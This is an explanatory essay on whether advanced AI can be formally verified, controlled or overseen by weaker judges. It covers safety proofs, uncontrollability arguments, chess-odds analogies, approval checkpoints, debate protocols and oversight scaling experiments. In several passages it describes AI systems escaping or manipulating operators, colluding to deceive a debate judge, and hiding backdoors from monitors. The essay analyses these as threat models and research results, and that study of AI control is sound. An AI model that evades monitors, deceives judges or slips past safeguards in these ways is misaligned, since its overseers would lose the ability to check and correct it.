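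Großmann's 2026 preprint *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* reports similar results from Agarwal's 2026 preprint *No Certificate for Alignment*. According to Großmann, Agarwal shows that deciding whether a system satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, which process each input in a single pass, and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. NP-hard problems include many scheduling and packing problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify such a property when the range of inputs is unlimited.

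*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), another preprint, connects the two cases. It studies small networks, some only four units wide, that take their own output as the next input. Verifying them gets harder as the permitted number of rounds grows, from NP-hard to undecidable when there is no limit. This supports Melo and colleagues' worry about loops and their argument for a counter.

Großmann points out that these worst-case results don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. NP-hardness means that, as far as anyone knows, every method will be slow or wrong on *some* large cases. Solving very large Sudoku grids is NP-hard too, but a puzzle setter who fills in the grid first and then removes numbers never has to solve the puzzle. Engineers who write a program and its proof together, as Tegmark and Omohundro recommend, have the same advantage over developers who train an enormous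 network first and look for a proof afterwards.

### The gap between the proof and the world

Even if the engineers produce a correct proof, they will have proved only that a formal system has a formal property. The specification and the world model could both still be wrong.

Tegmark and Omohundro admit that "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to specify, and propose starting with easier goals, such as making it impossible to get into a computer without valid credentials. But even that specification leaves a lot out. An intruder who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so the break-in meets the specification. They also mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. Even a provably correct lock would have opened for anyone who guessed that code.

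Harm to people is far harder to define than entry without a password. Großmann's example is an AI that helps a pharmaceutical company optimise how a protein binds. As far as anyone knows today, this may be harmless. Later, a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same work becomes useful for making a weapon. To predict this danger, a world model would have needed facts that nobody knew or that didn't exist yet. The verifier could treat every protein as potentially dangerous, but it would then block most of pharmacology.

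A powerful planner also makes errors in a world model more dangerous. A weather forecast that is right 99 days in 100 is very useful, partly because nothing selects for the days when it is wrong. An AI that searches through millions of plans for the one with the best predicted result may well choose one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish that a world model is safe. Errors can enter at any stage, from observation to feedback, and persist when the model updates.

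*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that people can analyse formally and whose errors they can measure, so that the agents can detect and correct departures from what their designers specified. This would help in conditions similar to those in which the errors were measured. But people would want a superintelligence in large part to do things nobody has done before, and the measurements would be least informative in those cases.

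A safety proof also relies on assumptions about the machine that runs the system. In a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel worries that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". Surprises within known physics seem more likely to matter. In some memory chips, reading one row of cells repeatedly and quickly can change the data in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer that the usual description of memory had left out. If a proof that a program cannot alter protected memory assumes that reading leaves other data unchanged, it fails on such a chip, even though every step of the proof is valid.

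Tegmark and Omohundro list this as an open problem. They want engineers to bound the error that comes from treating a physical device as a computation, and to design hardware that detects every physically possible attack. They accept that an adversary with enough energy could probably destroy any device, so they propose chips that erase their secret keys on detecting tampering.

Proofs can still be useful. A proof that a program never sends data to a particular port rules out a whole class of mistakes and attacks, and it depends on a fairly simple model of one computer. But to prove that a system will never harm anyone, we would need a model of biology, politics and human psychology, and it's hard to see how anyone could trust such a model enough for the proof to add much.

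### What a checkable design gives up

How many acceptable programs a checker fails to approve depends heavily on the requirement and on the quality of the checker. In Pérez-Acle's experiments, the crudest sound test for safety approved only programs with no forbidden instruction anywhere. It approved 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five. For the equivalent secrecy test, the share fell from 35.3 to 10.9 percent. Better methods correctly judged the safety of 98.2 percent of all programs of up to four instructions. These are toy programs, and the percentages won't carry over to AI systems, but they suggest that better checkers can approve many of the safe programs that crude ones reject.

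Coverage can also be poor where people most want it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) tests a certificate for systems built on language models. The certificate is sound, but it applies only when a certain inequality holds, which was the case for 98 to 100 percent of long paragraphs but only 20 to 30 percent of short queries written to cause trouble.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues accepted in an earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), that a penalty for running too long would reduce a system's capabilities "in the time-domain". An agent that must stop after an hour can't manage a year-long project unless someone restarts it, and then the guarantee has to cover the restarts too.

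Tegmark and Omohundro, by contrast, expect no loss of performance. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and that once a network has discovered a good algorithm, ordinary software can run it just as efficiently. Other AI systems could therefore extract the algorithm from the trained network and rewrite it as code that engineers can verify. This assumes that a reasonably compact algorithm exists, which is plausible for sorting a list. But a language model's skill might consist largely of a vast number of loosely related patterns, and code translated from them could be as hard to verify as the network. Tegmark and Omohundro presented the conversion as a goal the field had not yet achieved. They also described having an AI write out its own knowledge as code, but worried that this might need an AI of at least human level, by which time it could be too late.

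The loss would be smallest for tasks whose results a machine can check without much knowledge of the world. A system that may only submit formal proofs of theorems people choose could be extremely useful, and the checker wouldn't need a theory of human welfare. A system that negotiates treaties or runs a company can't work under that restriction, since almost everything it does matters because of how it affects people.

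A developer who accepts these losses may still face competitors who don't. A proof about one system doesn't restrain another, and if the verified system is slower or can do less, its owner may lose customers or influence to people who skipped the verification. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this, and note that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) leaked within a week. They propose protecting dangerous facilities first, starting with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, and then AI chips and the factories that make them. Every supplier of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to ensure that the hardware ran only code with a proof of compliance. They compare this to the approval of new drugs, except that the hardware would enforce the rule automatically.

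Protecting facilities could help even if some developers refused to take part. A DNA synthesis machine that required a proof of safety would require it for every AI, verified or not, though a rival could look for an unprotected machine. Restricting the chips would be more thorough, but it would require secure hardware that nobody had built when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote, and agreement among governments and manufacturers worldwide. It would also have to deal with the powerful chips that people already own, which run any code.

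## Must a less capable overseer lose to a more capable opponent?

Without a safety proof, overseers must rely on safeguards that could fail, such as monitoring, restricted access and an off switch. Some researchers argue that a much more capable system would sooner or later get past all of them. They mean a system that has a goal its overseers would block. A system without such a goal might still do harm by accident, but it wouldn't search for weak points in the safeguards.

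The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, and Aguirre, in *Control Inversion*, both argue along these lines. Neither sets the argument out as a list, but if we combine what they say there with what Yampolskiy says in interviews, the premises are roughly these:

1. The system has aims that its overseers would block, so it looks for ways past their safeguards.
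2. The safeguards on anything so complex always have flaws.
3. A much more capable system finds flaws that its overseers did not foresee, and can exploit them.
4. The first serious failure may be irreversible.
5. The safeguards have to hold for as long as the system exists.

If all five are true, the overseers eventually lose control, perhaps for good.

Aguirre mainly defends the premises about conflict, arguing that a superintelligence would be faster, more strategic and more capable than its overseers. He adds that competition between developers would weaken whatever safeguards they began with. *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an earlier version of Yampolskiy's paper, quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's claim that greater intelligence will always find a way round measures devised by a lesser one.

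Yampolskiy deliberately focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasons that anyone who could control such a system could also control easier ones. That is true, but failure in the hardest case wouldn't show that easier systems can't be controlled, and he himself says that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable. He thinks that technical progress will eventually force us to face the hardest case anyway, and that we will get only one chance at it.

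Yampolskiy concludes that we can at best make AI safer, never 100 percent safe, and that this isn't good enough when humanity's survival is at stake. But we already live with small risks of extinction, such as from asteroids, so he needs some estimate of how likely failure is to show that "safer" isn't good enough.

Yampolskiy also complains that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable, even in principle, and that researchers should have checked this before investing so much in it. He does quote Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that anyone who calls the problem impossible is making a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of. The lack of a proof that control is possible leaves the question open, since people built bridges for thousands of years before anyone could prove that one would stand.

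### Perpetual motion

Yampolskiy has compared controlling superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the premises of this argument from an interview he gave on the Lex Fridman podcast. In their reconstruction, permanent control would require a "perpetual safety machine". Building one would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more, while the system modified itself and perhaps stored parts of its code elsewhere. Two other premises are that formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, and that there is no second chance after an existential disaster. The language models also inferred an unstated premise, that nobody has ever kept complex software bug-free indefinitely.

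A patent examiner can reject a perpetual motion machine without finding the mistake in the drawings, because energy is conserved in every part of every machine. Nobody has found a similar conserved quantity that would rule out a weaker party restraining a stronger one. Such a result would settle the question, but until someone finds one, the comparison with perpetual motion is only an analogy.

The analogy is also misleading about time. A machine that creates energy from nothing can't work even for a second, whereas Yampolskiy's premises allow control to last for years and rule out only a guarantee that it lasts forever. The Earth has orbited the Sun for more than four billion years without breaking any law of physics, and control that lasted that long would satisfy most people.

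The premises about bugs do form an argument, but a safeguard with a bug does not necessarily fail. A bug in a monitoring program might only make it print the wrong date. To escape, a system needs a bug that it can find and reach, that gets it something it wants, and that no other safeguard makes up for. Three independent safeguards that each fail on one day in a hundred will all fail together on about one day in a million. This calculation is much less reassuring against a capable opponent, which could wait for one safeguard to fail and then attack the other two.

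Koçak and colleagues compare Yampolskiy with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects defenders to keep finding countermeasures, as they have after earlier breakthroughs. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

### The law of requisite variety

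The law of requisite variety, published in 1956 by the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, is the closest thing this area has to a conservation law. It concerns a regulator meant to keep something steady despite disturbances. "Variety" means the number of different possibilities, so a regulator with three responses has a variety of three.

Suppose a ship may meet 12 different crosswinds, and the helmsman has only three rudder settings. With the rudder in any one position, each wind puts the ship on a different course. However cleverly the helmsman matches settings to winds, at least one setting has to serve for four or more winds, and those winds then put the ship on at least four different courses. In general,

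number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses,

which here gives 12 ÷ 3 = 4. To hold a single course in every wind, the helmsman would need at least 12 settings.

Chin and colleagues make requisite variety one of their conditions for being in control. For them, this includes the force of a controller's responses, how often the controller can intervene, and whether its decisions use all its power. A superintelligence could presumably do far more things than its overseers have responses for, so Ashby's law of requisite variety may seem to rule out control.

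But the calculation holds only if, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Many safeguards are designed to break this condition. Suppose a bank lets an AI system propose 12 kinds of payment, and a clerk can approve, change or refuse each one. Refusing any of the 12 leads to the same outcome, in which no money moves. That one response handles all 12 disturbances, and it would handle 12 million just as easily. Turning off the power works the same way, provided the system can't prevent it.

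Overseers can also reduce the number of disturbances by limiting what the system may do. If the bank's software accepts only three kinds of payment, three responses might be enough to guarantee a single outcome even when the condition holds. The bank also may not need a single outcome, since four different outcomes would do if all were acceptable.

These measures make the system less useful, and a clerk who refuses everything makes it useless. They also work only if the bank has counted every way the system can send money. We can't use Ashby's law to determine whether the bank has done so, so the answer still depends on whether a more capable system will find flaws that its overseers missed.

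### Machinery that maintains itself

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry argue that control would fail in the long run even if no machine were trying to defeat it. Their argument is about self-sufficient learning machinery, meaning machines that learn and can operate, repair and reproduce themselves without people. They describe control as a loop in which a controller senses its surroundings, models them, simulates what will happen, compares the result with what people need and corrects the difference. Every step loses something, since sensors miss most of what goes on, models simplify it, and small errors can grow into large ones. The machines affect the world in far more ways than any controller could track, even one built into them.

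Ellen accepts that all control is incomplete and that the important question is whether the control we can have exceeds the control we need. Ellen and Landry think it doesn't, because of a kind of natural selection. Components that happen to affect the world in ways that help them last and spread become more common over time, whether or not any machine intends it. Chips don't need oxygen, and hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people do. Selection would therefore gradually change the planet to suit the machines, and over hundreds of years the chance of human extinction would approach certainty.

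Selection can work without anyone intending it, but it needs variations that get copied and that affect how many copies are made. Whoever runs the factories can limit these variations, for example by checking each new component against a fixed design. Ellen grants that people can select aeroplanes to suit human needs, because people build them, but thinks this stops once machines build themselves. An aligned system might do the checking for us, although Ellen and Landry doubt that it could track enough of its own effects. So their argument mainly applies once people have given up control of production. It gives us a reason to keep that control, but it doesn't show that we have to give it up.

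Even over unlimited time, disaster isn't certain if the yearly risk falls fast enough. If the chance of losing control were 1 percent every year, the chance of keeping it for a century would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and would keep falling towards zero. But if the chance were 1 percent in the first year and then halved every year, the total chance over all future time would be less than 2 percent. The yearly risk might fall if people learned from near misses, or rise if the machines kept getting more capable. Ellen and Landry would have to prove that it can't fall fast enough, and Ellen's outline of the argument leaves out the formal reasoning.

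### Chess with missing pieces

To do anything, an intelligent system also needs knowledge, resources and permission to act, and its overseers decide how much of each it starts with. Chess at odds, in which the stronger player begins without some of their pieces, gives us some idea of how far the overseers' advantage can make up for a lack of ability.

Chess players measure their strength in Elo points. If your opponent's rating is D points higher than yours, your expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

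1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400)).

Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points below their opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 9 percent. With a gap of 800 points, the expected score is about 1 percent, and with a gap of 2,450 points, it is less than one in a million.

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, describes an experiment against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. titotal had a rating of about 1100 and won about 2 percent of the games in which Stockfish started without a rook, but about half of those in which it started without two bishops. To do as well on level terms, a player would need a rating of about 3550, by titotal's estimate. Two bishops therefore made up for a gap of about 2,450 points.

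But Stockfish's developers don't train it for such games. Another program, Leela Chess Zero, has versions trained to play with pieces missing against opponents that imitate human players, and these do much better. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that in slow games a person needs an international rating of about 2600, which is strong even for a grandmaster, to break even when Leela starts without one knight, and about 2000 when it starts without two.

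| Missing pieces | Program | Human rating needed to break even | Gap offset, if the program's rating is 3550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One knight | Leela | about 2600 | about 950 points |
| Two knights | Leela | about 2000 | about 1,550 points |
| Two bishops | Stockfish | about 1100 | about 2,450 points |

These figures are rough, since they come from different rating lists and rather few games, and two bishops are worth a little more than two knights. But these problems probably don't explain all of the large difference between Leela and Stockfish. A handicap that gives the weaker side an even game against a program that has never practised with it may be far too small against a program that has.

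The weaker side also needs time to think. In blitz games, Leela played without its queen and its human opponents without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026) reports that Leela was scoring over 86 percent after 300 games against strong players, including several international masters and a grandmaster. The humans had about three minutes per game, while Leela spent only a second or two on each move.

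*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (Gillen, 2025) collects games from the chess website Lichess in which the chess engine Leela starts without some of its pieces. The 14 handicaps range from two knights to a queen and both rooks. Gillen suspects the results make Leela look stronger than it is, because people who keep winning tend to stop or choose a harder game, while people who keep losing carry on. Many players also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. Still, Gillen says playing against Leela feels like playing while tired, because you keep blundering. Leela can't win back a queen by force against perfect play, but hardly anyone plays perfectly.

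People can learn to beat Leela when it plays without its queen. One player with a blitz rating of about 2470 told Gillen that they lost the first few games, slowly worked out what to do, and were getting above 50 percent after about 70 games. Overseers who must not lose even once couldn't learn this way, although they could practise on weaker systems or in simulations.

Another commenter, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, beat Leela after several failed attempts when it played without its bishops and knights. The commenter traded pieces whenever possible, until Leela had so few moves left that the commenter could check each one for danger. The commenter concluded that superhuman search is much more powerful in a large space of possibilities than in a small one. If this is true outside chess, restricting a system's options also reduces how much it gains from being more intelligent.

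In the extreme case, Leela would have only its king and could never win, however much the program improved, because a lone king can't give checkmate. This refutes the claim that a more intelligent system can *always* find a way round its constraints. But a lone king doesn't give anyone a good game, and a superintelligence restricted to the same degree would do nothing useful, so nobody would build one.

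Less drastic handicaps can stop being enough as the opponent improves. According to a comment on Gillen's post, the versions of Leela that give odds improved by hundreds of Elo points in about a year. Gillen thinks Leela could improve further by searching more deeply or learning each opponent's likely mistakes.

Chess may make the overseers' position look better than it is. The rules are complete, both players can see the whole board, and Leela can't add a piece, bribe the arbiter or persuade its opponent to resign. Overseers of an AI system don't have a full list of its possible moves. But they can sometimes pause the system for a week and examine what it has done, while a chess player has to reply to every move before the clock runs out. Gillen recommends a game against Leela for people who feel sure that structural advantages beat intelligence. The numbers from chess don't transfer to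 I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, which would be further above us than Leela is, and at many more things. They do show that both the handicap and the gap in ability affect the outcome.

### Limiting power and knowledge

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that what a system may do and know is a better target for restrictions than how intelligent it is. Luuk uses "control" for the system's own power over the world, meaning the set of actions it has permission and ability to carry out. Its competence is then

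IKC + KC + C,

where I, K and C stand for intelligence, knowledge and this kind of control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term covers what the system can achieve by discovering new things, the second what it can do by following known procedures, and the third what it can do through sheer power. Halving C halves the total, while halving I reduces only the first term. If C is zero, so is the total, however intelligent the system is.

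This follows from how Luuk wrote the formula, so the formula alone isn't evidence for it. Luuk supports the claim with examples. Archimedes was brilliant but couldn't have discovered relativity, because he lacked the mathematics and experimental results that led to it. Rulers of ordinary ability, by contrast, have done enormous harm because they commanded a state.

Luuk also ran a simulation in which agents look for useful discoveries among many useless ones. An agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best option instead of choosing at random. If a fraction r of the options are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is β + (1 − β)r. When useful options are very rare, an agent with β = 0.9 is therefore about nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1. In a simulated digital setting, the more intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast, but this fell to 2.8 times as fast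 after Luuk added ten steps that required a slow authorisation.

Luuk describes checkpoints where agents must wait for approval as disproportionately effective against superintelligent agents. If one agent needs 90 days for a task and another needs 10, the second is nine times as fast. If both also have to wait 30 days for approval, they need 120 and 40 days, and the second is only three times as fast. The wait reduces the faster agent's relative advantage, but that agent still finishes first, and the overseers have gained 30 days.

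The agents in this simulation always wait for approval and cannot forge a signature or bypass the checkpoint, so the simulation doesn't test whether a checkpoint would hold against a system that tried to get around it. All the agents also choose from the same kinds of options, whereas people worry that a superintelligence would think of something nobody else had. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration of the formula, not a model of real AI systems.

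Luuk discusses the objection that a superintelligence would simply break through, calling it the "universal exploitability premise". It holds that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to critical authority, and that a superintelligent agent will find it. Luuk accepts that, if the premise is true, trying to achieve safety by restricting the agent's power is ultimately futile and only alignment is left. But Luuk denies that the premise follows from superintelligence. The agent would have to locate the flaw, obtain the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do all this depends on the particular installation.

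Luuk is right that the premise doesn't follow, and people can at least examine a particular installation for evidence. But this is no reason to think existing installations would pass. Luuk also concedes that the case is weaker in purely digital settings, such as automatic money transfers, where a system can find and exploit flaws at machine speed. For these, Luuk recommends putting "physics in the loop", for instance by requiring physical keys or approval from several people. A system that manipulated one operator would then still need the others. Manipulating all of them would be harder, but a superintelligence might be able to do it.

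Companies also have commercial reasons to remove anything that slows their systems down, as Luuk acknowledges. Aguirre thinks people will give up their advantages in much this way. In a passage Clark quotes, he predicts that as AI grows more intelligent and autonomous, it will "more and more absorb power" instead of giving people power as a tool does. If he is right, the overseers do act first, but they use that opportunity to give up their advantages.

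### Gap, options and time

A less capable overseer doesn't have to lose. The risk depends on the size of the capability gap, the options left open to the system, and how long the safeguards have to last. These factors also compound one another. If a system can only submit formal proofs to a small trusted checker, making it more intelligent may give it few new ways to cause harm. But if it can use the internet, spend money and talk to its operators, each increase in intelligence may help it find options that nobody thought to block.

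Suppose the system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of getting past its safeguards. The chance that it succeeds at least once is about 0.07 percent over a week and, if nothing changes, about 67 percent over 30 years. Safeguards that are reasonable for a short research project could therefore be reckless for a permanent installation.

Yampolskiy and Aguirre are mostly thinking of a superintelligence with a huge advantage, a wide range of options and no time limit. Overseers would probably lose to such a system, though this is a judgement rather than a theorem. They can improve their chances by giving the system less to do and less time to do it, but they then get less from it. Nobody knows how large the capability gap can become before a system restricted enough to be safe is too restricted to be worth running.

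## Can a weaker judge check the work of a stronger system?

A restricted system is worth running only if people can use what it produces, which requires telling good work from bad. They may not have to be as capable as the system to do this, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while, but if someone suggests 83 and 97, you only have to multiply them. For suitably chosen numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find the factors, yet a phone can check a proposed pair in an instant. The check works regardless of how clever the person who proposed the pair is or what they want.

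In computer science, P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly, and NP is the class whose "yes" answers it can check quickly, given the right evidence. Many questions that people would put to a superintelligence have no evidence that can be checked quickly. In scalable oversight, a weaker judge supervises a stronger system on such questions, often with help from other AI systems.

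### Questioning an unlimited prover

Suppose a friend tells you that two balls have different colours, but you are colour-blind and they look the same to you. You put them behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, show them again and ask whether you swapped. If the colours really differ, your friend can always tell. If they don't, your friend has to guess, and even a superintelligent friend would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row, unless your expression gave the answer away.

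In an interactive proof, a verifier of limited ability questions a prover of unlimited ability and uses random choices to catch lies. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other people's recent work, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that a fast verifier can settle this way, with as small a chance of error as desired. PSPACE is the class of questions that can be answered with a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps only after a very long time. It includes the question of who would win a version of Go with a limited number of moves on an enormous board. Computing the winner directly could take longer than the age of the universe, but the verifier can get the answer from a fairly short conversation with an untrusted prover.

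A sum illustrates the main trick. Suppose a formula has 100 variables, each of which can be 0 or 1, and the prover claims that its values over all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations add up to K. The verifier can't add up that many numbers, so it asks how the total depends on the first variable alone. The prover replies with a polynomial, such as 3x³ + x + 5, and the verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to K. If K is wrong, any polynomial that passes this check must be wrong too.

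The verifier then picks a random number r from about a billion possibilities and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value at x = r, which is a claim about the other 99 variables. (The arithmetic wraps round at a large prime, as hours do on a clock.) If no variable in the formula has a power above three, a false polynomial agrees with the true one at three points at most, so the chance that they match at r is at most about three in a billion. If they differ at r, the prover has another false claim to justify. After 100 rounds, the claim is about a single value of the formula, which the verifier can calculate. The probability that a false claim goes undetected through all the rounds is at most about 3 in 10 million.

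This safeguard, like a proof checker, holds no matter how much more capable the prover is than the verifier. But an honest prover might need an astronomical amount of computing power to answer the verifier, and nobody can write most of the questions people care about as formulas.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second AI do the questioning. Two debaters answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

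Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are really 78,498. She has to say how many lie below 500,000 and how many above. If she says 41,538 and 36,962, Bob says that the second number is wrong, and she has to split the upper half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge can settle the dispute by checking some additions and testing that number, without counting the primes.

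Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle every question in PSPACE if the judge is fast and accurate and the debaters play perfectly. Interactive proofs can settle the same class of questions, but debate uses a second prover with opposed interests and doesn't require the judge to do any algebra, so it might also work for arguments in ordinary language. In one example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge can decide this point without comparing everything about the two places.

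Irving and colleagues call the complexity result an analogy, because real debaters don't have unlimited computing power. Real judges also make mistakes, and the researchers worried that people might believe whatever they already wanted to hear. The result also assumes the debaters remain opponents, but two capable systems might both do better by deceiving the judge together.

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, identified 59.4 percent of the digits correctly from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the correct answer won for 88.9 percent of the images. This is encouraging, but the debaters' advantage was seeing the whole image, and they could not lie about a pixel. A superintelligence could make claims much harder to verify.

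### Flaws that neither side can find

In the debate about primes, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on debates with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose fatal error is very hard to locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution to it.

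Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a 600-digit number is prime. Bob runs a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't find its factors, so he knows she is lying. Alice then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. To show which claim is false, Bob would have to factor the number. If he challenges a range at random, he will probably pick one about which Alice is right. Checking evidence is easier than finding it only once someone has found it, and here Bob, the honest debater, has to find it.

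*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate (2023)* describes debates in which the honest side has the higher expected payoff even if it can only use efficient strategies. However, the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge, so they can no longer save effort by expanding only the disputed part.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob, the estimator, can express doubt without locating the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each a probability. Alice then picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and defends her view by dividing that subclaim further. She gains points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she gets its direction right. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining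 claim.

With the ten ranges, Bob can give each of Alice's claims a probability of 90 percent. If Alice can't find the false claim either, she will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she repeats the trick in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point. An error that Alice can't locate therefore helps her very little.

An honest Alice must also be able to win, which requires her to know whether each subclaim is true and to have a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 40/10, or 4. A proof with 1,000 essential steps is much less stable. If exactly one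 step is wrong and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, each has only a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, but the proof certainly fails, so ρ is 1,000.

Bob can defeat a correct argument if it isn't stable. This makes debate less useful, but it doesn't let false arguments through. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check mathematical proofs, leaving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

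Other limitations matter more for safety. The guarantee holds only on average over a given range of questions, so the prover could still lie about a rare question where lying would be especially valuable. It also assumes that human judgement in the last round is correct. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the true answers, which nobody has, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. Bob needs only modestly more computing power than Alice if each round has few subclaims, but the bound on how much he needs includes a factor of 4,096 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

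The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because its definition of stability contained a mistake. Three of the six researchers on the July 2026 version found and fixed the mistake. So even a short, formal argument about how to check arguments can contain an error that specialists miss at first.

### Measuring oversight as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often real overseers succeed, which theorems about ideal debaters don't show. They used games between language models in which one side, the Guard, tries to maintain oversight and the other, Houdini, tries to defeat it. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret enemy among them. In Debate, a judge tries to pick the correct side of an argument. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for sabotage hidden in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop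 an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

Engels and colleagues took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website that gives models Elo ratings based on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. As in chess, a model rated 400 points below another wins about one comparison in 11. They also gave each model two ratings for every game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, and fitted lines to show how these rise with general ability. They used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the initial Guard.

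| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. These estimates already include the benefit of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which, once trusted, oversees an even stronger one.

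The benefit of nesting depends on the game. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. By the formula that Engels and colleagues use, a Guard facing a Houdini 800 points more able succeeds about 9 percent of the time. If the gap is split into two equal steps, the chance that both succeed is 25 percent, and with four steps the chance that all succeed is about 33 percent. With eight steps it falls to about 27 percent, because more steps have to succeed, even though each is easier. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, splitting the gap doesn't help.

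The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because Engels and colleagues told the models to play these roles instead of training them to deceive, and another language model decided who won the Wargames. The strongest Houdinis were better than weaker ones at producing a working backdoor, but not at hiding it. The calculation of nested oversight makes an important optimistic assumption, that a Houdini that loses its game becomes a trustworthy Guard. Catching a system hiding one backdoor doesn't ensure that it will report the next. Still, the results don't support the idea that oversight will remain effective without deliberate effort as models improve.

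### Each generation controls the next

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, and that this can apparently continue indefinitely. The argument is attractive because each step up in capability is small. People oversee a system slightly more capable than themselves, that system helps them oversee the next, and so on.

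This step-by-step approach resembles a proof by induction, but every step of such a proof must be certain. If each step has a 95 percent chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten steps succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. For 100 steps, it is about 0.6 percent. A 95 percent chance of completing ten steps would require about a 99.5 percent chance of success at each one.

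The steps probably wouldn't be independent. If they all used the same method, and it either worked every time or failed every time, the chance of getting through all ten would still be 95 percent. At worst, if no two failures ever happened together, it would be 50 percent. People could also repeat a step if they noticed it had failed. If they caught four out of five failures in time, their chance of getting through ten independent steps would rise to about 90 percent. Repeating steps wouldn't help much against a system that was good at concealing a failure, which is the case that worries people most.

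*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a reply to Belrose and Pope, objects that success with systems below human level tells us little about whether such systems can oversee superhuman ones. Belrose and Pope could answer that their chain never requires such a large jump. But the reply points out that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer who has trained one human-level system can immediately run many copies, which together might be superhuman. The chain might therefore contain a large jump at the point where people can no longer check the work themselves.

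### Who supervises the supervisor?

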